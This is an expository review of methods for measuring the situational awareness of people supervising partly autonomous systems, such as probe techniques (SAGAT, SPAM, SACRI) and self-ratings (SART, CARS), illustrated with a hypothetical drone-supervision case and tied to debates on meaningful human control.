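# Measuring the situational awareness of people who supervise partly autonomous systems, and what it says about meaningful human control

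## What a supervising operator must know, and what meaningful human control means

Situational awareness (SA), often written "situation awareness", is what a person notices about their surroundings, what they take it to mean and what they expect to happen next. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have measured it in pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers, nurses and robot operators. These measurements matter more as jobs shift from operating a machine to watching it operate itself. The person watching has to notice when the machine goes wrong and step in, which requires knowing roughly what is going on. Scholars and diplomats use the term "meaningful human control" for the condition in which people actually direct such a system and can answer for what it does.

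### One operator, four drones

In a hypothetical case, an operator at a ground station watches four drones search a rural road network for a mobile missile launcher. Each drone flies itself, points its own camera and runs software that labels the vehicles it films. The operator chose the search area and the target list before launch. Forty minutes in, the third drone's software mislabels a flatbed truck loaded with irrigation pipe as a launcher. The drone leaves its search lane to follow the truck, and in ninety seconds it will send the truck's coordinates to a strike team unless the operator cancels. Those ninety seconds are the operator's time budget, which is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when intervening still works. A control failure occurs if the operator cancels too late, cancels the wrong drone's track or never notices the problem.

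The operator's work here is supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines this as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the job into six functions, all of which occur in the drone case. The operator plans the search, programs the target list, monitors the four video feeds, diagnoses the false label, intervenes by cancelling, and learns that this software confuses pipe with missiles. Monitoring fills nearly the whole shift, but the operator is there for diagnosis and intervention, which are needed rarely and without warning.

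The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) puts supervisory control one step below full autonomy on a scale that begins with fully manual work. Under supervisory control, the system takes in information, decides and acts, while the human sets goals and can intervene. Engineers also call this "on-the-loop" control. At full autonomy the human cannot intervene. An example is the F-16's collision-avoidance system, which takes control at the last possible instant before the aircraft would hit the ground, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

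The most widely used account of what an operator needs to know to cancel in time is the three-level model of Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who was the Air Force's chief scientist when *Autonomous Horizons* came out. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's definition, in which SA consists of perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. In the drone case, perception means seeing that the third drone has left its lane and that a "launcher" label has appeared. Comprehension means realising that long tubes on a flatbed in farming country are probably pipe, so the label is probably wrong. Projection means foreseeing that the coordinates will go out in ninety seconds and that the drone's own stretch of road will be unwatched in the meantime.

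An operator can reach one level without reaching the next. For example, an operator who reads the label and trusts it has perceived everything on the screen but misunderstood it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, therefore advises researchers who question operators during a task not to combine the scores for the three levels into one.

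The operator needs this knowledge about the drone as well as the truck. The National Academies say a human overseer has to be aware of, among other things, an AI system's status, its present and likely future performance, and the information it holds. An operator who knows that the software does badly with long cylindrical loads will doubt the label sooner than one who knows only the road.

### Falling out of the loop

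Forty quiet minutes make all of this harder. People who watch a task instead of doing it can lose both awareness and readiness to act, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The US Air Force describes it as a delay in detecting that something has gone wrong, followed by a delay in working out what it is. Both delays use up the same limited time, so an operator who takes forty seconds to notice the new label and another fifty-five to see why it is wrong has missed the deadline.

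Researchers have proposed several causes. One is reduced vigilance. People are bad at monitoring for long stretches, and according to the Air Force, their attention can start to slip after as little as thirty minutes. Another is passive processing. An operator who steered the camera by hand would learn about the road by deciding where to look, whereas the drone supervisor receives images that the software has already chosen.

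Poor feedback from the machine can leave even an attentive operator uninformed. Suppose the software gives the "launcher" label a probability of only 58 percent, but the screen shows the label without the number. The operator could watch attentively for the whole shift and still lack the best clue that the label may be wrong. The Air Force notes that even highly trained pilots have turned out not to understand every mode of their automated navigation systems. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a worse case, the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which the pilots did not know that the software forcing the nose down existed.

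Operators can also rely on the system too much. Ideally, a person's trust matches how well the system performs a particular task in a particular situation. If the software has labelled two hundred vehicles correctly, it is reasonable to accept the next label, but for the pipe truck that would be a mistake. Recommendations also bias people's judgement. According to the Air Force, people combine a machine's advice with what they know themselves, so a faulty aid can make a mistake more likely than no aid at all. Software that points out problems with a decision after the person has made it avoids this bias.

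Improving the machine does not remove the problem and may make it worse. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this the automation conundrum: the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less aware its operators are and the less likely they are to manage a takeover, the moment when a person resumes control. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in 1983. As Hollnagel and Dekker retell it, a company installs automation because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The designer also leaves the operator the tasks that were too hard to automate, often with little support.

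Design can reduce the effect somewhat. The Air Force reports that people keep their awareness more easily when automation gathers information or carries out tasks than when it generates options or chooses among them. The drones in the invented example automate nearly everything, including the decision to follow the truck and report it, which is about the worst arrangement for the operator's awareness.

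### Is awareness one thing, and who has it?

Over-reliance is often called "complacency", but some researchers object to this kind of explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that complacency substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a broad concept into measurable parts. They add that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They want researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance.

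In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Sidney Dekker applies the same kind of argument to SA itself. Complacency is given as the reason an operator lost awareness, and the lost awareness is then the only evidence of complacency. In Dekker's view, "loss of situation awareness" means only that the investigator now knows more than the operator did then. After a mistaken strike, anyone could list the farm, the pipe and the 58 percent as clues. Dekker mentions a case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost SA and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people.

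Circularity is a good objection to verdicts reached after an accident, but a much weaker one to probes, which are questions a researcher puts to the operator before anyone knows the outcome. The answer to a probe such as "Which drone has left its search lane?" is right or wrong whatever happens next. The remaining doubt is whether correct answers to many probes measure a single thing. Moens and colleagues quote a critic for whom SA is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". If that is right, a single SA score mixes attention, memory and reasoning, and a researcher would learn more by measuring each separately.

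Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, accept the concept of SA but hold that it belongs to the whole system of people and tools, and that the system loses it, not the individual. Their example is a 2007 collision between a truck and a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, that killed eleven passengers. The official investigation found no causal fault in the crossing or its warnings and concluded that the truck driver, for reasons it could not determine, had not responded to them in time. The driver was prosecuted and acquitted by a jury. Salmon and colleagues found that the organisations responsible had not passed on reports of earlier near misses, that the risk assessment tool had understated the danger, and that physical features at the crossing hid the train. The driver had used the crossing once a week for seven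 years without meeting a train.

A researcher of this school would study the drone case by mapping who or what held each piece of information, and when. The planning staff's map might show the farm, the software's log would hold the 58 percent, and another unit might have reported the same error last week, but none of this reaches the operator. Tracing the information this way could well lead to better repairs than a reprimand would. The theoretical claim behind the method is weaker. Salmon and colleagues defend the claim that awareness emerges from the system by saying that it cannot be reduced to individual cognition, which only restates the claim. What one person knows also still matters for control, because only the operator can cancel.

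Another theory is that SA is a continuous loop, in which expectations guide where people look and what they see revises those expectations. Measurement here is "never theory neutral", as Moens and colleagues put it, since each theory calls for different data. If SA is knowledge in one person's mind, the natural method is to ask that person questions. If it is a process, researchers record eye movements or have operators think aloud. If it belongs to the system, they chart messages and displays.

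In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues measured participants' SA in a military planning task in three ways. They froze the task to ask probe questions, had participants rate their own SA afterwards, and interviewed them about critical incidents. No two of the measures correlated significantly, and only the probe scores correlated with performance on the task. The team concluded that the methods were measuring different things, but one or two of them may not have measured anything well.

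### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is control in which people can understand, direct and answer for what an autonomous system does. The phrase took hold in the debate over autonomous weapons, and scholars and governments still define it in different ways. Most accounts agree that a cancel key is not enough. The drone operator has one, but can't use it to direct the drone without knowing that there is something to cancel. The operator has to comprehend the drone's label and doubt it to understand what the drone is doing, and has to foresee the transmission in time to direct the drone. It also seems unfair to make someone answer for a strike that they could not have foreseen. Awareness therefore seems necessary for meaningful human control, but it is not sufficient, because an operator may know that the truck carries pipe and still lack the authority, the time or the working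 radio link to stop the drone.

The National Academies write that when AI works at high speed or on large volumes of data, nobody expects the human on the loop to catch an error before it happens. The human may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves. Awareness of patterns, such as the software repeatedly mistaking pipe for missiles, then matters more than awareness of what a particular truck is carrying. A test with questions only about individual trucks would not measure awareness of these patterns.

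### What makes a measure good, and the four families

Using an SA score as evidence about control requires knowing how good the score is, which researchers judge mainly by three properties. One is sensitivity, which is whether a measure detects a difference in awareness that ought to exist between test conditions. If one group of operators works with a display that shows the 58 percent and another with a display that hides it, a sensitive measure should tell the groups apart. Reviewers express sensitivity as the percentage of studies in which a measure found the difference that theory predicted. This method assumes the prediction is correct, so when a measure finds no difference, it may have missed a real one, or the two displays may have left people equally well informed.

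Predictive validity is how strongly the scores correlate with performance, at the time or later. For example, operators with high scores might cancel more false tracks. Some authors use the term for a measure's ability to predict SA itself. Performance cannot simply stand in for awareness, however strong the correlation, because an operator might cancel the right track by luck, or understand everything and press the key a second too late.

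A reliable measure gives consistent results. Two observers who watch the same operator should give similar ratings, a repeated test should give a similar result if nothing has changed, and questions meant to measure the same thing should get consistent answers. Researchers check the consistency of answers with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that normally runs from 0 to 1, and commonly treat values above 0.70 as sufficient. Repeated tests of SA are hard to interpret because SA can change within seconds, so a different score ten minutes later may reflect either an error in the measure or a true change in the operator.

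Moens and colleagues collected reviews covering more than 477 separate studies and found 38 tools for measuring situational awareness. They sorted the tools into four groups by whether a tool measures awareness directly or infers it from something else, and whether it relies on someone's judgement or on data that others can check.

- **Probes** are direct and checkable. The researcher asks which drone has left its lane and compares the answer with the facts.
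- **Self-ratings** are direct but rest on judgement: after the run the operator scores their own awareness on a numbered scale.
- **Observer ratings** come from an expert, usually a trained one, who watches how the operator or crew behaves and scores it against fixed items.
- **Physiological metrics** are readings from the body, such as heart rate, brain activity and, most often, eye movements. An eye tracker can show that the operator looked at the third drone's window. It cannot show what the operator made of the label.

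Of the 25 tools whose setting the reviews reported, researchers had used 21 in simulation and 12 in real work, with some used in both. They had tried 26 of the 38 tools on healthcare professionals, nine on pilots and six on drivers, so anyone testing a drone supervisor will often be using a tool that was tried on people in a rather different job.

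## Asking operators questions about the situation

The most direct way to find out what an operator knows is to ask, then check the answer against the facts. But a question can disturb the work, point the operator towards something they had missed, or give them time to look the answer up. The two main techniques handle these problems in opposite ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher freezes a simulation and blanks the displays before asking anything. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks questions one at a time while the task continues and the displays stay visible.

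### How SAGAT works

Endsley developed SAGAT in the 1980s for fighter cockpits and describes the procedure in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), a volume of conference papers. Before running a simulation, the researcher does a goal-directed task analysis, interviewing experienced operators and breaking their job down into goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision requires. One of the drone operator's goals is to keep false coordinates from reaching the strike team, so the operator has to decide whether each "launcher" label is right. That decision depends on the label itself (perception), whether the vehicle's shape and surroundings fit it (comprehension) and how soon the coordinates will go out (projection).

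Each piece of information at the bottom of this tree can become a probe. The probes should cover the whole job, including the state of the equipment, so the drone operator's set would also include questions about fuel, radio links and camera faults. Writing the probes takes a long time, and Moens and colleagues point out that they are harder to reuse for a new job than the items of a rating scale.

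Operators then practise, and Endsley found that three to five trial freezes are usually enough for them to get comfortable with the questions. In the real test, they do their job as normal and treat the questions as secondary. At a random moment, the simulation stops and the screens go blank. The operator answers as many questions as possible in a fixed time, often two minutes, and guesses when unsure, since experienced people also rely on educated guesses at work. Then the simulation resumes. If several operators share the simulation, the researcher stops and questions them all at the same time and does not let them talk to each other.

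Endsley leaves the first three to five minutes free of freezes, so that operators can build a picture of the situation, and keeps freezes at least a minute apart. Within those limits the timing has to be random, because operators work out the pattern and prepare for it when freezes coincide with particular events. The choice of questions should be mostly random too. An operator absorbed in the first drone may see no point in a question about the third, but the third may have just gone wrong. If the researcher asked only about whatever mattered most at that moment, the operator would learn from the questions where to look once the simulation resumed.

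Suppose a freeze comes thirty seconds after the third drone's software mislabels the pipe truck. The computer draws five questions from the set, and the operator answers them as follows.

| Question | Level | Correct answer | Operator's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which drone, if any, has left its search lane? | Perception | Drone 3 | Drone 3 | Right |
| Which drones show a "launcher" label? | Perception | Drone 3 | Drone 3 | Right |
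| Which vehicle label, if any, is probably wrong? | Comprehension | Drone 3's | None | Wrong |
| Whose stretch of road will be unwatched a minute from now? | Projection | Drone 3's | Drone 3's | Right |
| In how many seconds will coordinates next go out? | Projection | 60 | 120 | Wrong |

Most of the correct answers come from the simulator's log. The log doesn't contain the answer to the third question, so an expert who can see everything decides what a fully informed operator would have said. Numerical answers count as right if they are close enough, which might mean within fifteen seconds either way for the last question. The score counts skipped questions as wrong and leaves out questions that weren't asked in this freeze.

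A researcher can learn very little from a score of three out of five, because one freeze is a tiny sample. Endsley recommends collecting 30 to 60 answers to each question for each design under test. If operators know the answer 70 percent of the time, the standard error of the measured percentage is about 8 points with 30 answers and 6 points with 60. With smaller samples, researchers would miss all but very large differences between designs.

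Suppose the researcher compares a display that shows the software's 58 percent probability with one that hides it, and collects 40 answers to each of the five questions on each display. On the question about the doubtful label, operators who can see the probability are right 28 times and operators who cannot are right 18 times. If the answers are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. On each of the other four questions, the displays differ by at most one answer, usually in favour of the display that hides the probability. The total scores are 144 out of 200 against 137 out of 200, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Adding the scores obscures the display's effect on the one question it should have affected, which is why researchers analyse SAGAT question by question, or at least level by level. Testing five questions separately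 gives five opportunities for a fluke, so it is best to say beforehand which question ought to differ.

### How SPAM works

SPAM is most closely associated with air traffic control. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) used it with air traffic control instructors handling simulated traffic. They also used SAGAT, along with a self-rating scale and a count of how many planted errors the instructors caught. They describe SPAM as a query technique without a memory component, because the traffic display stays on throughout.

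In the controllers' version, a telephone rings at the workstation, and the controller picks it up when ready for a question. For the drone operator, the prompt "Ready for a question?" might appear in the corner of the screen. The operator presses "yes" after three seconds, and the screen shows "Which drone has left its search lane?" The operator types "3" after another 1.6 seconds. A colleague in the same situation also types "3", the correct answer, but takes seven seconds and checks all four video windows first, so the first operator apparently knew the answer without having to look for it. Most people get most answers right when the displays are in view, so researchers rely mainly on how long the correct answers took.

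Researchers treat the three seconds before the operator says "yes" to the ready prompt as a measure of workload, because busy people take longer to accept. They treat the time the operator then takes to answer the question as a measure of awareness. Without the prompt, a slow answer might mean that the operator didn't know, or that the operator was busy redirecting a drone. The prompt doesn't fully separate workload from awareness, because an operator may accept at once while still half occupied with something else, or may check all four windows before accepting in order to do well. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM scores do correlate with workload, which the prompt was supposed to prevent.

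SPAM also rests on a different idea of awareness. According to *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)*, an undated guide to the method, awareness may simply involve knowing where to find information when it is needed. A drone operator doesn't need to memorize four fuel levels if they can quickly check the gauges. On this view, a blank-screen test underrates people who sensibly rely on the display for details.

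SPAM also has the practical attraction of not interrupting the task. Loft, Morrell and Huf (2013), in *Using the situation present assessment method to measure situation awareness*, chose it for a simulated submarine task in which participants tracked vessels and used fixed rules to decide whether to engage them. They built the questions from a goal-directed task analysis with expert submariners, as a SAGAT researcher would, but argued that stopping a dynamic task can be inappropriate in some kinds of work.

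### True, false, and how sure

The percentage of right answers can be misleading when an operator tends to favour one answer. Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, a review for the US Air Force, gives the example of pilots who tend to attack when they are unsure whether an aircraft is friend or foe. These pilots will attack nearly every enemy, but also some friends. Signal detection theory, a statistical approach, separates an operator's ability to tell two things apart from their tendency to favour one answer.

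Take a test of 40 statements such as "Drone 3 has left its search lane", of which 20 are true and 20 false. An operator who answers "true" to a true statement scores a hit, and one who answers "true" to a false statement scores a false alarm. Suppose the operator has 16 hits and 6 false alarms. The hit rate H is 16/20, or 0.80, and the false alarm rate F is 6/20, or 0.30. The usual measure of the ability to tell true from false is

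d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. Here z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.37. An operator who was guessing would average zero. A second operator has 18 hits, which looks better, but also has 12 false alarms. This operator's d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or 1.03. The extra hits came from a readiness to say "true", and the second operator actually knows less.

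The Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA) combines this kind of scoring with a confidence rating. After each statement, the operator also says how sure they are. Suppose two operators both have 16 hits and 6 false alarms, and so judge 30 of the 40 statements correctly, or 75 percent. One reports an average confidence of 77 percent and has a fair idea of how much they know. The other averages 95 percent, a difference that accuracy scores alone would miss. If the first operator marked eight of their ten wrong answers as doubtful and the second marked eight as certain, they will probably behave very differently when the pipe truck appears. The first may zoom in on the load, while the second lets the coordinates go through. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, repeat Endsley's warning that low awareness combined with high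 confidence may be especially dangerous.

Nuclear engineers have a related test, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), which Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe in Garland and Endsley's volume. As in SAGAT, the researcher freezes the simulator, but turns the operators away from the displays instead of blanking the screens, and asks about trends. The operator might have to say whether the level in the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure, has risen, fallen or stayed the same. The researcher can ask about the recent past, the present or the next few minutes for each of 35 such quantities, which makes 105 possible questions, and asks twelve of them at each freeze. Reporting a significant drift that happened is a hit, and reporting one that didn't is a false alarm.

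Collier and Follesø scored the answers with A′ instead of d′, because A′ does not assume that the underlying distributions are normal. When H is larger than F, the standard formula is

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / 4H(1 − F)

which gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The operator with 16 hits and 6 false alarms would get 0.83. A′ is also convenient for short tests. An operator with twelve questions may easily catch every drift, and d′ is infinite when the hit rate is 100 percent.

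The first trials of SACRI were small but mostly encouraging. Both licensed operators scored lower as the simulated faults got harder. The six research staff ranked roughly in the order of competence that the researchers had predicted, and their scores fell just after a fault began. The researchers also stopped a list of alarms from updating for part of the time, which should have lowered scores. Instead, among the three better-qualified staff, A′ averaged 0.81 just before the list resumed updating and 0.62 just after. Collier and Follesø suggest that the live list, on top of a graphical overview of the alarms, gave these people too much to take in. With only three people, the difference may also have been chance.

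### How often probes find the difference

Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies, which covers SAGAT, its variants and SPAM, is the largest test of whether probes detect differences in awareness. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected the difference that theory predicted in 85.5 percent of 152 studies. Many of those studies departed from the procedure by asking questions only at the end of a trial, freezing the task only once or twice, or combining all the answers into one score. The figure was 94 percent among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, compared with 64 percent for SPAM.

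These percentages are shares of studies, so the 94 percent is not the fraction of an operator's knowledge that SAGAT captures or the accuracy of a given operator's score. A study with eight participants counts as much as one with eighty, and a tiny statistically significant difference counts as much as a huge one. Studies that found no significant difference are also less likely to be published, which would raise all of the percentages.

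Good practice may explain only part of the gap between 94 and 85.5 percent. Working back from the published figures gives about 80 percent for the 88 studies that departed from the procedure, so good practice does seem to help. But it includes analysing each question or level separately, which creates more chances to find a difference. With twelve independent questions and the usual 5 percent threshold, at least one question will show a spurious difference in 46 percent of studies. If a study counts as a success whenever any of its questions shows the expected difference, part of the improvement could come from these extra chances.

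For a comparison with SPAM, the 85.5 percent is probably the fairer figure, since it uses the SAGAT studies unfiltered. The gap is still about 20 points. One likely reason is that SPAM depends on response times, which are noisy because they also vary with reading speed, typing speed and how busy the person is. SAGAT's inventor carried out the meta-analysis, but a gap that large would require a lot of generous coding. The variants have too few studies for percentages to mean much. SACRI found the expected difference in three of four studies, and QUASA in four of six.

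Such counts also depend on what researchers predicted. With SACRI's alarm list, the same data would count as a failure of the measure if they had expected the live list to help, but as a success if they had expected it to cause overload.

### Whether the questions disturb the work

Endsley has tested several times whether freezing a task affects performance, since a freeze seems far more disruptive than a question asked while the task runs. In one experiment she varied the number of freezes in simulated air combat from none to three and found no effect on kills or losses. Expecting a freeze could also change how pilots fly, so she tested that too and reports the results in Garland and Endsley's volume. Six former fighter pilots each flew fifteen missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions they knew there would be no freeze. In the rest they knew one might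 come, and it came half the time. Kills were almost identical in all three conditions. The pilots died slightly more often when they expected a freeze that did not come, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This result is reassuring but not conclusive. Kills and losses are coarse measures, and pilots could shift their attention a good deal before either changed. The statistical test also treated the 90 missions as independent, although only six people flew them.

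Other studies also suggest that SPAM disrupts operators more than SAGAT does. Moens and colleagues cite a review in which none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance, whereas 6 of 15 found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload. However, finding no harm in 11 studies is still compatible with SAGAT causing harm in as many as one study in four. A construction study also found SPAM the less intrusive of the two, and some reviewers call SAGAT intrusive. Still, it makes sense that SPAM would be more disruptive than it seems, because the drones keep flying while the operator reads a question about them, whereas SAGAT freezes the simulation.

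Stephen Small, an anaesthetist at Harvard Medical School, reports in the same volume that he adapted SAGAT for simulated operations, interrupting each scenario of 30 to 45 minutes four to six times. The trainees quickly learned to check the monitors whenever the questioner walked in. The waveforms vanished at once, but the numbers faded more slowly, so the trainees could still read them. Small also tried letting the rest of the surgical team carry on while the anaesthetist answered, but the trainees said this distracted them because they worried about missing something.

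Questions can also teach people what to pay attention to. Fracker argues that people learn from each probe that they should watch that item in future, with an implied penalty if they don't. He suggests ending the mission after the first freeze and never using the same person again, but admits that this is impractical when pilots are scarce. Endsley suggests asking about so many things that nobody can prepare for them all, and running half of the trials without freezes if the researcher also wants to measure performance.

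That answer works less well for someone who supervises automation than for an air combat pilot, who is busy anyway. An operator who is asked "Which vehicle label, if any, is probably wrong?" can infer that labels may be wrong, even if the question is one of many and the others are about fuel. Any question also breaks the monotony. The drone operator is at risk of drifting off at minute forty because nothing has happened since the start, and answering three rounds of questions by then changes that. Endsley's experiments on freezes do not settle this, because her pilots were fighting four opponents and had no chance to drift off. A study of the out-of-the-loop problem that uses freezes may therefore underestimate the problem. The simplest remedy, which is close to Fracker's suggestion, is to use one freeze late in the session and more operators.

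### Memory and looking things up

An operator facing blank screens has to answer from memory, so a low score might mean only that they have forgotten. Information in working memory fades within seconds unless people rehearse it. Yet when Endsley varied the length of the freeze, experienced pilots made virtually no more errors after six minutes than at the start. She thinks this is because a tactical picture means something to an expert, unlike the random letters and digits in laboratory memory tests, and the expert can use long-term memory to hold it. Moens and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory.

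Fracker accepts the result but sees a new problem in the explanation. If pilots can draw on long-term memory, they may be working out the answer when the question arrives, from what usually happens in such situations, without having been aware of it beforehand. He calls this reflective awareness, as opposed to the momentary awareness that a pilot needs in the fight. A freeze can therefore overestimate awareness as well as underestimate it. For example, the drone operator might never have noticed the third drone leave its lane, but could infer it during the freeze from a vague memory that the view had changed. The answer would be marked correct, although the operator would not have made that inference if the simulation had kept running.

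Visible displays have the opposite weakness, since operators can look up the answers. Linkov and Vanžura describe an experiment with drivers. When the screen went black before the questions, experienced drivers answered more accurately than inexperienced ones. When the last image stayed on the screen, the difference disappeared, because the inexperienced drivers had time to find what the experienced drivers already knew. This is a good argument against using accuracy alone when the displays are visible, and it is why SPAM relies so heavily on response time.

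The argument that knowing where to look is itself a form of awareness has some merit, but how much depends on the time available. An operator who takes seven seconds to find the straying drone has lost little if the task allows ninety seconds, but has almost run out of time if it allows ten. SPAM records response times, so researchers could usefully compare them with the time the task allows as well as with each other.

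SPAM's deferral option is harder to defend, because letting operators postpone a question until they have a quiet moment biases the sample. If the prompt appears just after the false label and the operator accepts it a minute later, the answer describes the operator's awareness after the problem rather than during it. Endsley objects to SPAM on these grounds. Researchers can see from the acceptance times that the operator put the question off, but they can't recover what the operator knew when the prompt appeared. Removing the option would solve that but make the questions more intrusive.

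Both techniques miss some of what operators know. Linkov and Vanžura list the criticism that SAGAT cannot capture the unconscious part of awareness, and SPAM will also miss anything an operator cannot put into words. Small raises a similar worry about skilled anaesthetists, who could not always recall a randomly chosen number that had no bearing on the patient's problem. He thought that random questions might make good clinicians seem to have gaps in their understanding.

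### Reliability

There is surprisingly little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results, given how widely it is used. Moens and colleagues looked at a review of five studies, only two of which reported on reliability. Those results were positive but of low quality. In another study, with nursing students, Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.373 to 0.723, and most of that range is below the usual threshold of 0.70. Endsley cites a study that found SAGAT scores highly reliable, but it had only four participants. Moens and colleagues found no reliability evidence for SAGAT's variants or for SPAM.

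The most detailed test is an old one by Fracker. People with no pilot training monitored friendly, enemy and neutral aircraft on a screen on two consecutive days. Occasionally the simulation froze, an aircraft disappeared, and they had to show where it had been or say which of the three types it was. The correlation between the two days was 0.13 for location error, 0.49 for correct identification and 0.54 for identification speed. A correlation of 0.13 makes the location measure close to useless for judging individuals. Fracker blames uneven learning between the sessions, and suspects that he measured location more finely than people hold it in mind. Endsley's tolerance bands would help with the second problem.

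Asking more questions also makes a test more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, lengthening a test of reliability r by a factor of n raises its reliability to nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), provided that the new questions resemble the old ones. Fracker's identification probes had a reliability of 0.49, which would rise to about 0.66 with twice as many questions and 0.79 with four times as many. This is another reason to want 30 to 60 answers per question and to doubt studies with one or two freezes.

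Fracker's advice on scoring conflicts with the advice to keep the levels apart. He recommends adding answers into a total, because errors tend to cancel out. He warns against comparing a person's scores in different areas, because subtracting two related scores removes much of what they share and leaves mostly error. In the drone example, though, the total hid the one difference that mattered. Collier and Follesø's data may partly resolve this conflict. In their third SACRI study, scores on questions about the past, the present and the future did not correlate significantly with each other. If the parts of awareness really are that separate, comparing them is safer than Fracker feared, but the total is then an average of unlike things, and each part needs a long test of its own.

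Weak reliability matters less when researchers compare displays than when they assess people. Errors in individual scores largely average out across a group, so researchers can use SAGAT to show that one display informs operators better than another, even though it is a poor guide to whether a particular operator is fit for duty. An employer who wanted to certify drone supervisors by their SAGAT scores would need much better evidence than anyone has published.

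### Where probes cannot go

SAGAT needs a task that the researcher can stop. Endsley thought it might be possible to question one pilot in flight while another took the controls, but advised extreme caution. For remotely driven cars, Linkov and Vanžura consider probes useful on a closed circuit but clearly unsuitable on public roads. On the circuit, they would ask about the quality of the connection and about what the driver cannot feel remotely, such as the speed and the slope of the road. Researchers can in principle use SPAM during live work, and Moens and colleagues list probes among the tools researchers have used in real settings. But a question still takes some of the operator's attention, and few commanders would allow that while the operator was supervising a real strike. Command centres are also difficult because the people who would have to stop together may be spread over several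 sites. Salmon reviewed the existing techniques for such settings in *Situation awareness measurement* and concluded that none was yet both valid and reliable.

Researchers can work around this by replaying real events. Rodgers (1997) showed twenty active air traffic controllers re-creations of operational errors, in which controllers had let aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, and asked them at two points to report their awareness and workload. Another team filmed a nuclear control room at work, played the tapes to people who had not seen them before, and paused the tapes for SAGAT questions. Endsley notes that nobody knows how closely the awareness of people watching a recording resembles that of people doing the job. The resemblance may be closer for supervisors than for pilots, because supervisors spend most of their time watching. But viewers of a replay cannot intervene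 and are not responsible for the outcome, and those who know the replay contains an error will be looking for it.

Random freezes often miss short events, even in a simulator. Suppose the drone session lasts an hour, with three freezes at random times after the first five minutes. The chance that at least one falls within the ninety seconds between the false label and the transmission is about 8 percent. Collecting 30 answers to a single question in that window would take more than 350 such sessions. The researcher could deliberately freeze the simulation when the label appears, but operators who sit through several sessions would learn that a freeze signals a false label. Staging many false labels in each session would collect answers faster, but it would also turn a rare failure into a common one that operators expect.

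Real-time questions are no more suitable when operators have only seconds to act. If an operator has ten seconds and spends three accepting a prompt and five reading and answering the question, only two are left to deal with the drone. A sensible operator would ignore the prompt, leaving the researcher without an answer from the most important moment.

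## Ratings by operators and observers

Operators and observers can give their ratings once the task is over, so researchers can collect them even after a real mission. But nobody checks the ratings against the facts, so they may measure something other than awareness.

### How SART works

The most popular self-rating is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed for aircrew around 1990. After the task, operators rate ten items, usually from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and the researcher adds them up in three groups:

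- **Demand** is how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
- **Supply** is how alert the operator was, how hard they concentrated, how they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare.
- **Understanding** is how much information the operator had, how good it was and how familiar the situation seemed.

The overall score is

SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

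so awareness is supposed to suffer when a situation demands more attention than the operator supplies. Scores can run from −14 to 46. In the military planning task that Salmon and colleagues used to compare measures, the twenty students averaged 13.9 for demand, 20.15 for supply and 13.5 for understanding, which gives 19.75.

Suppose two drone operators fill in the form after the pipe truck incident, one who caught the false label and one who missed it.

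| Operator | Demand | Supply | Understanding | SART score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the label | 15 | 20 | 14 | 19 |
| Missed the label | 9 | 12 | 16 | 19 |

The first operator spent ninety tense seconds working out what the software had done, so they rate the situation as demanding and have some doubts about the information. The second had a quiet shift on a familiar road and no such doubts. Their scores are identical, and if the second operator had found the shift a little duller and rated demand at 6, they would have scored 22, more than the first operator. This is a serious flaw in a measure of supervision, because a person who falls out of the loop will often feel that the job is easy.

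Reporting the three groups of ratings separately would at least show that these operators had very different shifts. The evidence for combining the groups was always weak. When SART's developers had 24 Tornado pilots rate six written flying scenarios, the pilots' ratings of situational awareness correlated at 0.42 with understanding, but at only 0.04 with demand and 0.08 with supply.

The Crew Awareness Rating Scale (CARS) has separate ratings for awareness and mental effort. *Assessing Situation Awareness in Field Training Exercises* (Matthews and Beal, 2002) describes it as two sets of four questions. The first set covers how well people think they perceived, understood and anticipated events and identified their goals, and the second covers how much mental effort each of these took. An operator who can follow four drones only by giving them their full attention would score well on the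 first set but report high effort on the second, which would be useful to know when deciding whether to assign them a fifth. The Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS) is a version for infantry.

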